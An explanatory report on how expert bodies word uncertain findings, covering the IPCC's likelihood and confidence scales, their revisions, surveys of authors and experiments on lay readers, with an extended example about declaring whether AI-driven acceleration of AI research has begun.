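# Probability Words and Categorical Findings in Expert Declarations, from the IPCC to AI Safety Reports

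## Probabilities, categories and approval: the basic ideas

Governments often ask panels of experts to report on dangers that nobody can measure exactly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, does this for the climate. Other panels classify famines or decide whether a chemical can cause cancer, and since 2024 international groups of researchers have reported on the risks of advanced AI. A consensus declaration is a finding that such a body issues in its own name after an agreed procedure. The body has to decide how to word the finding, whether to include a probability, and who must agree to the wording.

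Take an invented case. A panel has spent a year on the question of whether AI acceleration has begun, meaning, for now, that AI systems doing AI research have made AI progress faster. It could publish any of these sentences:

- "The probability that AI acceleration has begun is 75%."
- "It is likely that AI acceleration has begun," with a published table in which "likely" stands for a probability of 66 to 100%, as it does for the IPCC.
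- "AI acceleration has begun."

The number is the most useful to someone making a decision. Suppose a ministry has worked out that an emergency inspection of AI laboratories is worth its cost once the probability passes 70%. That figure is its action threshold, the probability above which a decision-maker does better to act than to wait. If an expert panel puts the probability at 75%, the ministry acts, but it cannot tell from the number whether the panel based it on years of data or a show of hands.

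If the panel says "likely", the same ministry cannot tell whether the probability is above its threshold, because the threshold lies inside the range the word covers, which includes both 68% and 95%. But panel members who would put the figure at 70, 75 and 90% can all sign the sentence. Used this way, "likely" is calibrated language, meaning words tied in advance to a published scale so that the same word always has the same meaning. Without a scale, the reader learns much less from a word. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out four paths for AI up to 2030, from stalled progress to acceleration, and calls all four plausible. A reader cannot tell from that word whether a path has a probability of 5% or 50%.

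The last sentence is a categorical finding, a statement that something is or is not the case, or falls in a named class, with no probability attached. Lawmakers can easily attach legal requirements to such a finding. For example, a statute could require inspections from the day the panel makes it. But the panel must have decided how sure it needed to be, and the reader does not learn what that threshold was. If the panel waited until it was 95% sure, a ministry that would act at 70% may have wanted to hear from it months earlier.

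### How probable, and how well supported

None of the three sentences describes the quality of the evidence, and a high probability is easy to mistake for good evidence. Suppose somebody has tossed a coin 10,000 times and counted 5,000 heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half, which is as far from certainty as a probability can get, but the evidence for that figure is excellent. Now suppose a new drug has been tested in only one small trial, in which eight of ten patients recovered on the drug and five of ten on a placebo. A statistician who began with no view about either recovery rate would put the probability that the drug beats the placebo at about 91%, even though the evidence is poor.

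The two figures differ in how far new evidence could move them. Ten more tosses, all heads, would move the estimate for the coin from 50% to 50.05%. A second trial of the same size with the results reversed would move the estimate for the drug from 91% back to 50%. Anyone who can wait for the second trial therefore has a reason to do so, while the coin-tosser has no reason to wait for more tosses. The drug's figure also depends heavily on the statistician's starting estimate. A statistician who took into account how many promising drugs fail would have started with a lower figure and ended with a lower one.

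The IPCC distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, expressed by a word that stands for a numerical range. Confidence is a qualitative judgement of how well a finding is supported, based on the evidence and on how far experts agree. Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues (2011) explain in *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties* that IPCC authors judge evidence and agreement first, and give a probability only where the kind of evidence they have allows one. If they give a probability without high confidence, they are supposed to state their level of confidence as well. Ordinary English doesn't separate the terms this way ("I'm 90% confident" is a statement about probability), which is one reason the IPCC's usage takes some getting used to.

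### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Calibrated language means using probability words according to a defined scale, whereas forecasts are well calibrated when events occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply. A panel could follow its scale faithfully, writing "likely" only when its members put the probability above 66%, and still make badly calibrated forecasts if only four in ten of its "likely" outcomes came about. A forecaster who writes percentages and has never seen a word scale might be far better calibrated.

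To check probability forecasts, one has to collect several. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions on unrelated matters, each at 80%. About eight should come true. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and between seven and nine about 77% of the time. Such a forecaster would get five or fewer right in about one in thirty such sets, so a count of five is good grounds for suspecting poor calibration.

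Ten forecasts can also make an overconfident forecaster look well calibrated. If events given an 80% chance really happen only 60% of the time, the forecaster will still score eight or better about one time in six. A hundred forecasts make the difference clearer, since a well-calibrated forecaster should score around 80, give or take eight or so, and the overconfident one around 60.

A declaration on AI acceleration is a single forecast, which limits what readers can conclude from its outcome. If the panel states a 75% probability that acceleration has begun, and it turns out not to have, 75% may still have been the right figure. Readers could judge the panel's calibration only from a long record of other forecasts, preferably on narrow questions that can be answered by set dates. Categorical findings can be tallied only as right or wrong, which is cruder because it doesn't show whether the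 panel knew which ones were close calls.

### What AI acceleration means

AI models improve every year, but AI acceleration means a sustained rise in the rate of progress, in particular one caused by AI systems doing AI research. Evidence that progress has sped up does not necessarily show that AI is the cause.

Whether AI progress has sped up depends partly on the measure used. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement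 learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Progress in one stage could therefore speed up without the other. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports acceleration on other metrics but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

The speed-up that Epoch AI found came around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering. Human researchers could have made those changes without help from AI. If they did, AI research done by AI contributed little to the speed-up.

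AI research can also become more automated without AI progress speeding up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines such automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, from proposing ideas to analysing results, and proposes metrics for both its extent and the rate of AI progress. Neither measure can replace the other, because laboratories may need more and more automation merely to keep up their present pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises this possibility as a reason not to read rising automation as a sign of imminent take-off.

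Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses both claims in a test. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "dramatic acceleration" has occurred when the company observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall capabilities and it is plausible that the automation of research is substantially responsible. The baseline is the fastest extended progress from before AI contributed much to the research, or the rate the company would otherwise expect, whichever is higher. The outcome is a category, met or not met, but one of the two conditions depends on the word "plausible", which has no defined scale.

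Doubling the rate of progress is also harder than it sounds. In the policy's example, computing power for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years' worth of algorithmic progress.

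Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve the required speed-up in algorithmic discovery, which she puts at two to three times. Discovery takes experiments as well as people, and if computing power for experiments and human labour matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. Because the easy discoveries are made first, she raises her guess for the present to about ten times. She calls this very uncertain, and the equal weighting is an assumption. Whatever the exact figure, laboratory staff who report that AI has doubled their output are not reporting that progress has doubled.

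When METR examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it asked separately whether the growth of the company's capabilities had accelerated and how much of that was due to AI, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The 80% is a share of the speed-up, not a probability that AI caused it, though the two would look the same in a headline.

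The invented panel's 75% could lead to a similar confusion. Suppose its members were 95% sure that AI progress had sped up and, if it had, 79% sure that AI doing research was the main cause. The probability that both claims hold is 0.95 × 0.79, or about 75%. If the panel shortened its finding to "AI progress is accelerating", some readers would apply the 75% to the speed-up alone, which the panel considers 95% likely, while others would understand that it also covers the cause.

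### Who writes, who comments and who can refuse

Drafters choose the words of a text. Reviewers comment on the draft, but the drafters can reject their comments. Approvers must agree before the text can be released, so they can block a sentence until it is changed. Endorsers, in the ordinary sense, add their names to a finished text, and can do so without checking each sentence.

The IPCC uses some of these words in its own way. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2013), scientists write the drafts, experts review the first one, and governments and experts together review the second. Governments then "endorse" the result at one of three levels, according to an IPCC factsheet (2021). Approval means that governments have discussed and agreed on the text line by line, and it is reserved for the Summary for Policymakers, the short document at the front of an IPCC report. Governments adopt the longer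 Synthesis Reports section by section. They accept the full underlying reports as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject, without discussing them line by line. Acceptance is close to what most people would call endorsement, and approval is much stronger.

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel gave only technical feedback, the writers had full discretion over the content, and no government approved the text. Bengio and colleagues add a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

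People can influence a text beyond their formal roles. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, describes how governments try to shape its reports from the start, through the election of the bureau (the scientists who lead the work), the agreement on an outline and the nomination of authors. The approval session is only their last opportunity, so a government that contests nothing there may still have influenced the report.

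METR's work with Anthropic shows that reviewing a report does not mean endorsing it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had published its text months earlier and did not need METR's consent. METR itself wrote the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the basis for those conclusions.

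Two questions therefore apply to every consensus declaration: what form did the finding take, and who could change or block it? Answering the second requires checking the actual rules, because an "adviser" may hold a veto and an "endorsing" government may never have discussed the sentence in question.

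## The IPCC's scales of likelihood and confidence

The IPCC publishes a large assessment every six or seven years, in three volumes, one from each Working Group. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III the ways of cutting emissions. A volume can have 15 to 30 chapters, each with its own team, and an ecologist on one team should mean the same thing by "likely" as a physicist on another. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules for this in four pages. The IPCC adopted them for the assessment of 2013 and 2014 and kept the same framework for the Sixth Assessment, which it finished in 2023.

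### Rating the evidence

A chapter team starts from the published research on a possible finding and rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust. It considers the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of high-quality research give the same result. The team also rates agreement as low, medium or high. This means agreement among scientists in the field, not among the chapter's authors. It differs from consistency, since three weak studies may all give the same answer and still persuade few scientists.

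Two ratings with three steps each make nine combinations, and the team's next step depends on the combination.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No instruction | No instruction | Confidence or probability if possible |
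| **Low agreement** | The two ratings only | No instruction | Confidence or probability if possible |

Where a team cannot give a confidence level or a probability, it prints the two ratings themselves, as in "robust evidence, low agreement".

The five confidence levels run from very low to very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but no formula converts the two into a level, and two teams could reasonably assign different levels to "medium evidence, high agreement". Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to report findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and to explain why they include them. They also ask for a "traceable account" of every key finding, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind it, so that a reader who doubts a line in the summary can check its basis.

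Groups tend to converge on a view and then become too sure of it, so the note suggests that members write down their own estimates before the discussion starts. It also advises teams to evaluate and report two findings separately when one is conditional on the other. Under that rule, the invented panel on AI acceleration would have reported the speed-up separately from its cause.

### The likelihood scale

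A team adds a likelihood term only if it can put a probability on a defined outcome, such as a temperature being within a stated range. The probability can come from statistics, model runs or a formal survey of experts. If researchers know that a quantity will rise but have little idea by how much, the team normally gives only a confidence level.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
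| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use the starred terms when appropriate. The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, so a team need not argue over whether a probability is 65% or 67%. If the team has a more precise estimate, such as a range of 90 to 95%, it should preferably give that instead of a word.

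Most of the ranges are nested. "Likely" goes all the way up to 100%, so it includes everything that "very likely" covers, and an outcome with a probability of 97% is likely, very likely and extremely likely at once. The positive words therefore give a minimum probability and the negative ones a maximum. Authors are supposed to choose the most informative language they can support, so if they wrote "likely", they probably could not support "very likely". But the word may also be a compromise among authors whose own figures differed.

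Nesting also allows the IPCC to be too cautious without misusing the scale. If 97 of 100 findings it called "likely" turned out to be true, it would have been much too cautious but would still have used the word correctly. If "likely" meant 66 to 90%, the same record would count against the IPCC.

The note reserves "about as likely as not" for outcomes where the evidence supports a probability near the middle of the scale. A team that knows nothing about an outcome could easily misuse the term to mean fifty-fifty, when the correct wording is "limited evidence, low agreement".

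### Findings with no qualifier

Mastrandrea and colleagues also allow authors to state a finding as fact, with no uncertainty term, where evidence and understanding are overwhelming. The IPCC had already done this in 2007, when it called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

This report calls such a sentence a categorical finding, though it appears in a system built for probabilities. The note gives no threshold for making a categorical finding. "Virtually certain" starts at 99%, but to state something as fact, authors must also judge that they understand why it is true. One IPCC author, interviewed about the rules, asked where the boundary lay between an established fact and "very high confidence".

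*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly book on the IPCC, recounts that in 2021 a German delegate asked why a draft summary called it "virtually certain" that land would go on warming more than the ocean surface, instead of stating it as a fact. The IPCC authors answered that natural variability could temporarily mask the warming in the near term or with little global warming. They were confident about the long-run pattern, but the sentence also covered periods in which it might not show.

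### One finding from the literature to print

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average global temperature if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles and stays at that level. Researchers estimate it from climate models, from the warming measured since the nineteenth century and from the climates of the distant past. In 2007 the Fourth Assessment judged it likely to lie between 2 and 4.5 °C and very unlikely to be below 1.5 °C, but could not put a probability on values above 4.5 °C.

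The 2010 rules required the next team to review the lines of research, rate evidence and agreement, and settle on a level of confidence before choosing a probability word. They also encouraged the team to discuss the extremes, since an unlikely outcome can matter a great deal if it would be very harmful.

The Technical Summary of 2013 described climate sensitivity as likely between 1.5 and 4.5 °C (high confidence), extremely unlikely below 1 °C (high confidence), and very unlikely above 6 °C (medium confidence). The "high confidence" labels were optional, because a likelihood term on its own implies high confidence, but "medium confidence" had to be stated.

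The range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C was the same as the IPCC had given in 1990, 1995 and 2001, but the research behind it had grown a great deal in the 23 years since 1990. A statement of confidence gives authors a way to report such growth even when the range has not changed.

### From 2000 to 2010

In the first two assessments, each team chose its own way of describing uncertainty. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment. They defined confidence levels as probabilities, so "high confidence" meant a 67 to 95% chance that a statement was true. Working Group II adopted this confidence scale, Working Group I preferred likelihood words, and Working Group III used neither. The ranges for the likelihood words did not overlap, with "likely" meaning 66 to 90% and "very likely" 90 to 99%.

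In its next set of guidance notes, the IPCC (2005) gave the likelihood words their present open-ended ranges. It kept a numerical scale for confidence, now expressed as odds. "Very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10 and "very low" less than 1 in 10. A third scale used words to describe the amount of evidence and the level of agreement.

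This left authors with two numerical scales that were hard to tell apart. A statement with about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct also has a probability above 66%, so "high confidence" and "likely" could describe the same judgement. The lower confidence levels were even more confusing. If a claim has a 2 in 10 chance of being correct, its opposite has an 8 in 10 chance, so "low confidence" that rainfall will increase amounts to "high confidence" that it won't. Scientists who report low confidence usually mean that the evidence is too thin to support either claim.

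The Working Groups again took different approaches in the Fourth Assessment. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, Working Group I mostly used likelihood, Working Group II mixed likelihood with confidence, and Working Group III used only the ratings of evidence and agreement.

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures after a controversy over errors in the 2007 report. It found that Working Group II had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them, and that vague wording had made this easy. For example, "Climate change will affect farming in some regions" is almost impossible to refute, so authors can attach high confidence to it, but a minister of agriculture learns nothing from it. The 2005 notes had already warned authors not to make statements trivial just so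 they could assign them higher confidence.

The council made six recommendations on uncertainty. All three Working Groups should use the scale of evidence and agreement in their summaries, and add probabilities where appropriate. Authors should explain how they arrived at their ratings. They should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and explain the basis for them. They should stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. They should express probabilities in numbers as well as words. Where practical, they should use formal methods to collect experts' probabilities.

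The IPCC had already held its own meeting on the subject when the council reported on 30 August 2010, but it did not finalize the new note until November. The note followed some of the council's recommendations in full. It removed the numbers from the confidence scale, which ended the overlap with likelihood, and it made the traceable account a standard requirement. On other points it was weaker than the council's advice. It encourages formal surveys of experts "when appropriate", and it does not require authors to print the probability range each time they use a likelihood word. It also does not require them to include the ratings of evidence and agreement in a summary once they have converted those ratings into a level of confidence.

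### How authors use the scales

Mach and colleagues (2017) counted the calibrated terms in the Summaries for Policymakers and the chapters' executive summaries of the IPCC's Fourth and Fifth Assessments. They found more terms in the later reports, as *Uncertainty* recounts, and a wider mix of them. They also found a growing preference for confidence terms and fewer statements of low certainty in the Summaries for Policymakers.

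The same trends continued in the special reports of 2018 and 2019, on global warming of 1.5 °C, on land, and on the oceans and ice. The summaries of the land and ocean reports had about 11 uncertainty terms a page, while those of the Fourth Assessment had averaged 4.3. Confidence terms made up 79% of the uncertainty terms in the summary on 1.5 °C, 94% in the one on land and 98.5% in the one on the oceans. Ratings of evidence and agreement, which the InterAcademy Council had wanted in every summary, made up 0%, 1.5% and 0.5% respectively, though they were still common in the underlying chapters.

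Low-certainty findings also became less common from the chapters to their executive summaries, and again from there to the Summary for Policymakers. In interviews with 12 authors and two members of the IPCC's Bureau about the land and ocean reports, the authors explained that space in the summary was scarce and that they expected governments to object to statements in which the scientists themselves had little confidence. These are sensible reasons to drop a finding, but readers can infer little from a summary full of "high confidence" about how well scientists understand the subject as a whole, because the authors selected the findings partly for their certainty.

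The interviews also showed that the choice of term depends on habit and time. Some authors wrote a section first and added the uncertainty terms at the end. Most thought they could read the level of confidence off the matrix once they had rated the evidence and agreement, but two thought that confidence also involved a willingness to stand behind the finding personally. Others had trouble avoiding "likely" in its ordinary sense, and one of them used phrases such as "it is expected that" instead, which have no defined meaning.

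Differences between disciplines may explain some of the variation. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey of experts working on the Sixth Assessment and its special reports. The survey was opened by 346 people, but many skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the note's guidance on confidence, compared with 69% of earth scientists and about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered that question, so the 81% was 13 people.

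The experts also assigned confidence levels to seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement. They gave higher levels to stronger combinations, as the note intends, and weighted evidence slightly more than agreement. Low evidence with low agreement is the one combination for which the note tells authors to report the two ratings without a confidence level, but only 12% of the experts declined to give one.

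In another part of the survey, Kause and colleagues asked what range of probabilities best represented a term such as "likely" when it came with high or medium confidence. They counted an answer as accurate if all of it fell inside the official range.

| Wording | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
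| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The test is strict, since an expert who answered "60 to 80%" for "likely" would fail it for being a few points too low at one end. The question also asked for the experts' own best estimate, and not for the figures in the table. The difference between high and medium confidence is harder to explain away. Officially "likely" covers 66 to 100% whatever the confidence, but when it came with medium confidence the experts widened their ranges and moved them towards 50%. People who were helping to write IPCC reports were treating confidence as a correction to the probability. (Lay readers have difficulties of their own, which the next section takes up.)

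Some experts doubted that the scales suited their subject. "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" one wrote. *Uncertainty* makes the related criticism that requiring a calibrated term for every key finding makes it hard for research that describes or interprets human behaviour to become one, even where it would help people cope with climate change.

### What confidence adds to a probability

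The survey answers reflect an old dispute about how the two scales fit together. For example, the finding that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" shrunk in every month of the year since 1979 can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the authors are at least 90% sure of the finding, and "very high confidence" would have meant much the same, because they use the likelihood scale when they have numbers and the confidence scale otherwise. On the second, the 90% comes from a particular analysis of the data, and the authors still have to say how far they trust that analysis. Most of the authors interviewed leaned towards the second reading, but one held that "very likely" and "very confident" expressed similar levels of trust.

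A more radical objection is that a separate scale of confidence looks redundant if probability is a degree of belief, as many statisticians define it. Doubts about a model should then already be included in the probability. The small drug trial in the previous section suggests a reason to keep both scales, since its 91% did not show how easily a second trial could change the figure.

However, keeping both scales creates a logical problem, as the findings on climate sensitivity show. The IPCC had high confidence that the probability of a value between 1.5 and 4.5 °C was at least 66%. That leaves a probability of at most 34% for values above 6 °C, and a conclusion that follows from a high-confidence finding should also have high confidence. Yet the IPCC gave its finding about values above 6 °C only medium confidence, so it is unclear whether its confidence about that part of the range was high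 or medium.

Under a 2018 proposal, confidence should apply to a statement about probability, such as "the chance of more than 6 °C is below 10%", rather than to the outcome "more than 6 °C". Authors can then have medium confidence that the chance is below 10% and high confidence that it is below about a third. The second statement claims less, so the same evidence supports it better. Authors could therefore choose between a wider range of probabilities with higher confidence and a narrower range with lower confidence.

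The mathematics behind the proposal uses sets of probability distributions. A distribution is one complete way of dividing 100% among the possible values, and each level of confidence has a set of distributions that the authors have not ruled out at that level. Here are three candidates, none of which gives any probability to values below 1 °C:

| Distribution | 1.5–4.5 °C | Above 6 °C | All other values | Not ruled out at |
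|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 15% | Medium and high confidence |
| B | 70% | 20% | 10% | High confidence only |
| C | 50% | 20% | 30% | Neither |

Distribution C conflicts with the high-confidence finding that the middle range has a probability of at least 66%, so it is in neither set. B satisfies that finding but exceeds the medium-confidence limit of 10% on values above 6 °C. The high-confidence set therefore contains A and B, and the medium-confidence set contains only A. The probability range for an outcome at a given confidence level runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any distribution in that level's set gives it. A group of findings is consistent if such sets can be constructed for all of them, with each higher-confidence set containing the lower-confidence ones.

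This would give confidence a definite use in decisions. A city planning an ordinary drainage scheme might work with the medium-confidence set, while the designers of a barrier meant to last a century could require a plan that also copes with distributions like B. But the proposal does not specify how much evidence authors need for high confidence. It would also have them state a probability before judging their confidence in it, whereas under the 2010 note they judge confidence first.

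The proposal would also take some getting used to. It pairs a wider range of probabilities with higher confidence, whereas the experts in the survey gave wider ranges when they saw "medium confidence", as Kause and colleagues themselves point out. Mach and colleagues suggested a simpler change. They would abolish the confidence scale, rate scientific understanding on five levels, and normally print likelihood alone where authors can quantify it. Readers would have less to interpret, but the sentence itself would no longer show whether a probability rested on much evidence or little.

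### The Seventh Assessment

The IPCC left the 2010 note unchanged for the Sixth Assessment so that readers could compare its findings with those of the Fifth. It is now preparing the Seventh, and researchers are still proposing changes to the framework. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) recommends an update for quantitative studies of what climate policies achieved once introduced. Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note, co-wrote the paper. The IPCC does not have to adopt the recommendation.

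Miersch and colleagues complain that IPCC authors often assign confidence levels by expert judgement that nobody else could repeat. They want the judgement to start from systematic reviews, in which researchers search for all the studies on a question by rules fixed in advance and assess the quality of each. At present, a chapter team that wants to say carbon taxes reduce emissions might discuss the papers its members know and agree on "high confidence". With a systematic review, another team could check which studies were included, how good they were and whether their results agreed. Miersch and colleagues also propose intermediate steps for questions that have no such review.

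Miersch and Minx argue in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports* that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards in the health sciences. GRADE is a system from medicine for rating how far a body of evidence deserves trust. Randomised trials start with a high rating and lose marks for faults such as bias, conflicting results or too few patients, so a reader who disagrees with the final rating can at least see which faults lowered it.

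The IPCC's background material from May 2026 also covers systematic reviews and the evaluation of past climate policies (IPCC, 2026), but background material does not change the rules for authors. Even if the IPCC adopted the new method, it would help only with policies that governments have tried and researchers have studied. A chapter team would still have to rely on its own judgement about a technology that nobody has deployed, or a temperature that the planet has not reached in human history, because there are no past results to review.

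## Experiments on how readers understand the terms

A likelihood scale helps only readers who take "likely" to mean what the authors meant. Psychologists have tested whether readers do this by showing people sentences from IPCC reports and asking what probability the authors had in mind. Most subjects were members of the public who saw each sentence without the rest of the report.

### Putting numbers on IPCC sentences

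Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, and paid them $10 each. The subjects read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors intended, then gave the lowest and highest values that would also fit.

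One group saw only the sentences. A second also saw the IPCC's table of terms and could reopen it at any time with a click. A third saw the official numerical range next to the term in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it, 5 or 10 percentage points wide.

| Term | Official range | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
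| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

The medians for the positive terms are close to what the IPCC intended, but individual answers vary widely. A quarter of the subjects put "very likely" below 70%. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that each person tends to interpret a term consistently, but that people differ from each other. One reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, while another always takes it to mean at least 75%.

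Giving readers the table of official ranges helped only a little. Budescu and colleagues checked whether a reader's whole range, from lowest to highest, fell inside the official range. For "very likely", it did for 3% of readers without the table and 6% of readers with it. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

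Many subjects put the terms in the wrong order, for example by giving "very unlikely" a higher probability than "unlikely". Of those who saw no numbers in the sentences, 64% did this at least once. The experiment itself may have caused some of the confusion. The researchers had rewritten four sentences to get enough with negative terms, and three of these ended up with a double negative. In one, it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Anyone who lost track of the "not" would have answered near 90% when the right answer was below 10%.

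Budescu and three colleagues published a much larger version in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarised it for an IPCC meeting on communication. Everyone read eight IPCC sentences. One group had access to the table, and the other saw the range in each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". These are the shares of best estimates that fell within the official range:

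| Term | Table available | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

In every sample, readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended. Printing the range beside the word roughly doubled the share of correct estimates for the two extreme terms, but most estimates still fell outside the range.

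The table produced poor results because people hardly looked at it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in the international study clicked on the link to the table about one time in eight. It also gives figures from a US national survey that Budescu's group published in 2012. In that survey, 21% of best estimates fell within the official ranges when readers had no guidance, 19% when they had the table and 30% when the range was in the sentence.

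### Why estimates drift towards 50%

Averaging explains part of the drift, because a reader who misjudges "very likely" can go at most ten points above 90% but ninety points below it. Careless or confused answers therefore mostly pull the mean down. Suppose seven readers in ten answer 90% and the other three misread the sentence and answer 20%. The mean is then 69%, although most readers understood the term. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the public's mean estimate for "very likely" was 62%. The Illinois median of 86% is probably a better guide to a typical reader, though the two figures also come from different samples.

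The IPCC's ranges also differ from ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used the American answers from the international survey to work out which ranges would have suited those respondents best. The respondents had seen each term outside any sentence and given a lowest, a best and a highest value for it. The researchers used these values to build a curve for each person showing how well every probability fitted the term. They averaged each term's curves across respondents and drew the boundary between two terms where one average curve overtook the other.

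| Term | IPCC | Range derived from readers' usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

They then went back to British and Australian readers of the IPCC sentences. Of the British readers' best estimates, 50% fell within the new ranges, compared with 27% within the IPCC's. For the Australian readers, the figures were 45% and 25%. The new ranges matched better even though the readers had never seen them and had had access to the IPCC's table. However, the new range for "very likely" was 25 percentage points wide instead of 10, so estimates were more likely to fall within it whatever readers thought the term meant.

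A panel could not simply adopt the new ranges either, because it would have to call an outcome with a 45% chance "likely" even though it will probably not happen. Budescu suggested that the IPCC compromise by using ranges that are closer to ordinary usage but do not overlap, such as 60 to 85% for "likely". Authors would print the range each time they used a term and could narrow it where the evidence allowed.

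Very small probabilities are harder to convey because everyday language has few words for them. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* systematically reviews 24 studies in which people put numbers on probability words. Participants took "very likely" to mean 84% on average, close to the IPCC's range, but they took "rare" to mean a risk of 10%. On European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect affects at most one patient in a thousand.

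The sentence around a word matters as well. Wintle and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly Australians, about terms in statements from American intelligence reports and then about the same terms on their own. Their mean estimates can be set beside those of the 2012 survey:

| Setting | "Unlikely" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sentences, US national sample | 44% | 54% |
| Intelligence statements, volunteers | 29% | 73% |
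| The words alone, volunteers | 22% | 75% |

The Americans hardly distinguished the two words. The sentences they read were about climate change, on which many had firm opinions, and the 2012 and 2014 studies found that readings varied with ideology and beliefs about the climate. The Illinois study had found no such consistent pattern. Some readers may therefore have answered with the probability they believed themselves instead of the one they thought the authors meant, and better definitions would not change their answers.

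### The range beside the word

The main experiment by Wintle and colleagues compared four ways of giving readers the numbers that probability terms stand for. The 924 participants read eight statements with terms from the scale that American intelligence agencies use. The ranges on that scale do not overlap, so "likely" ends at 80%, where "very likely" begins.

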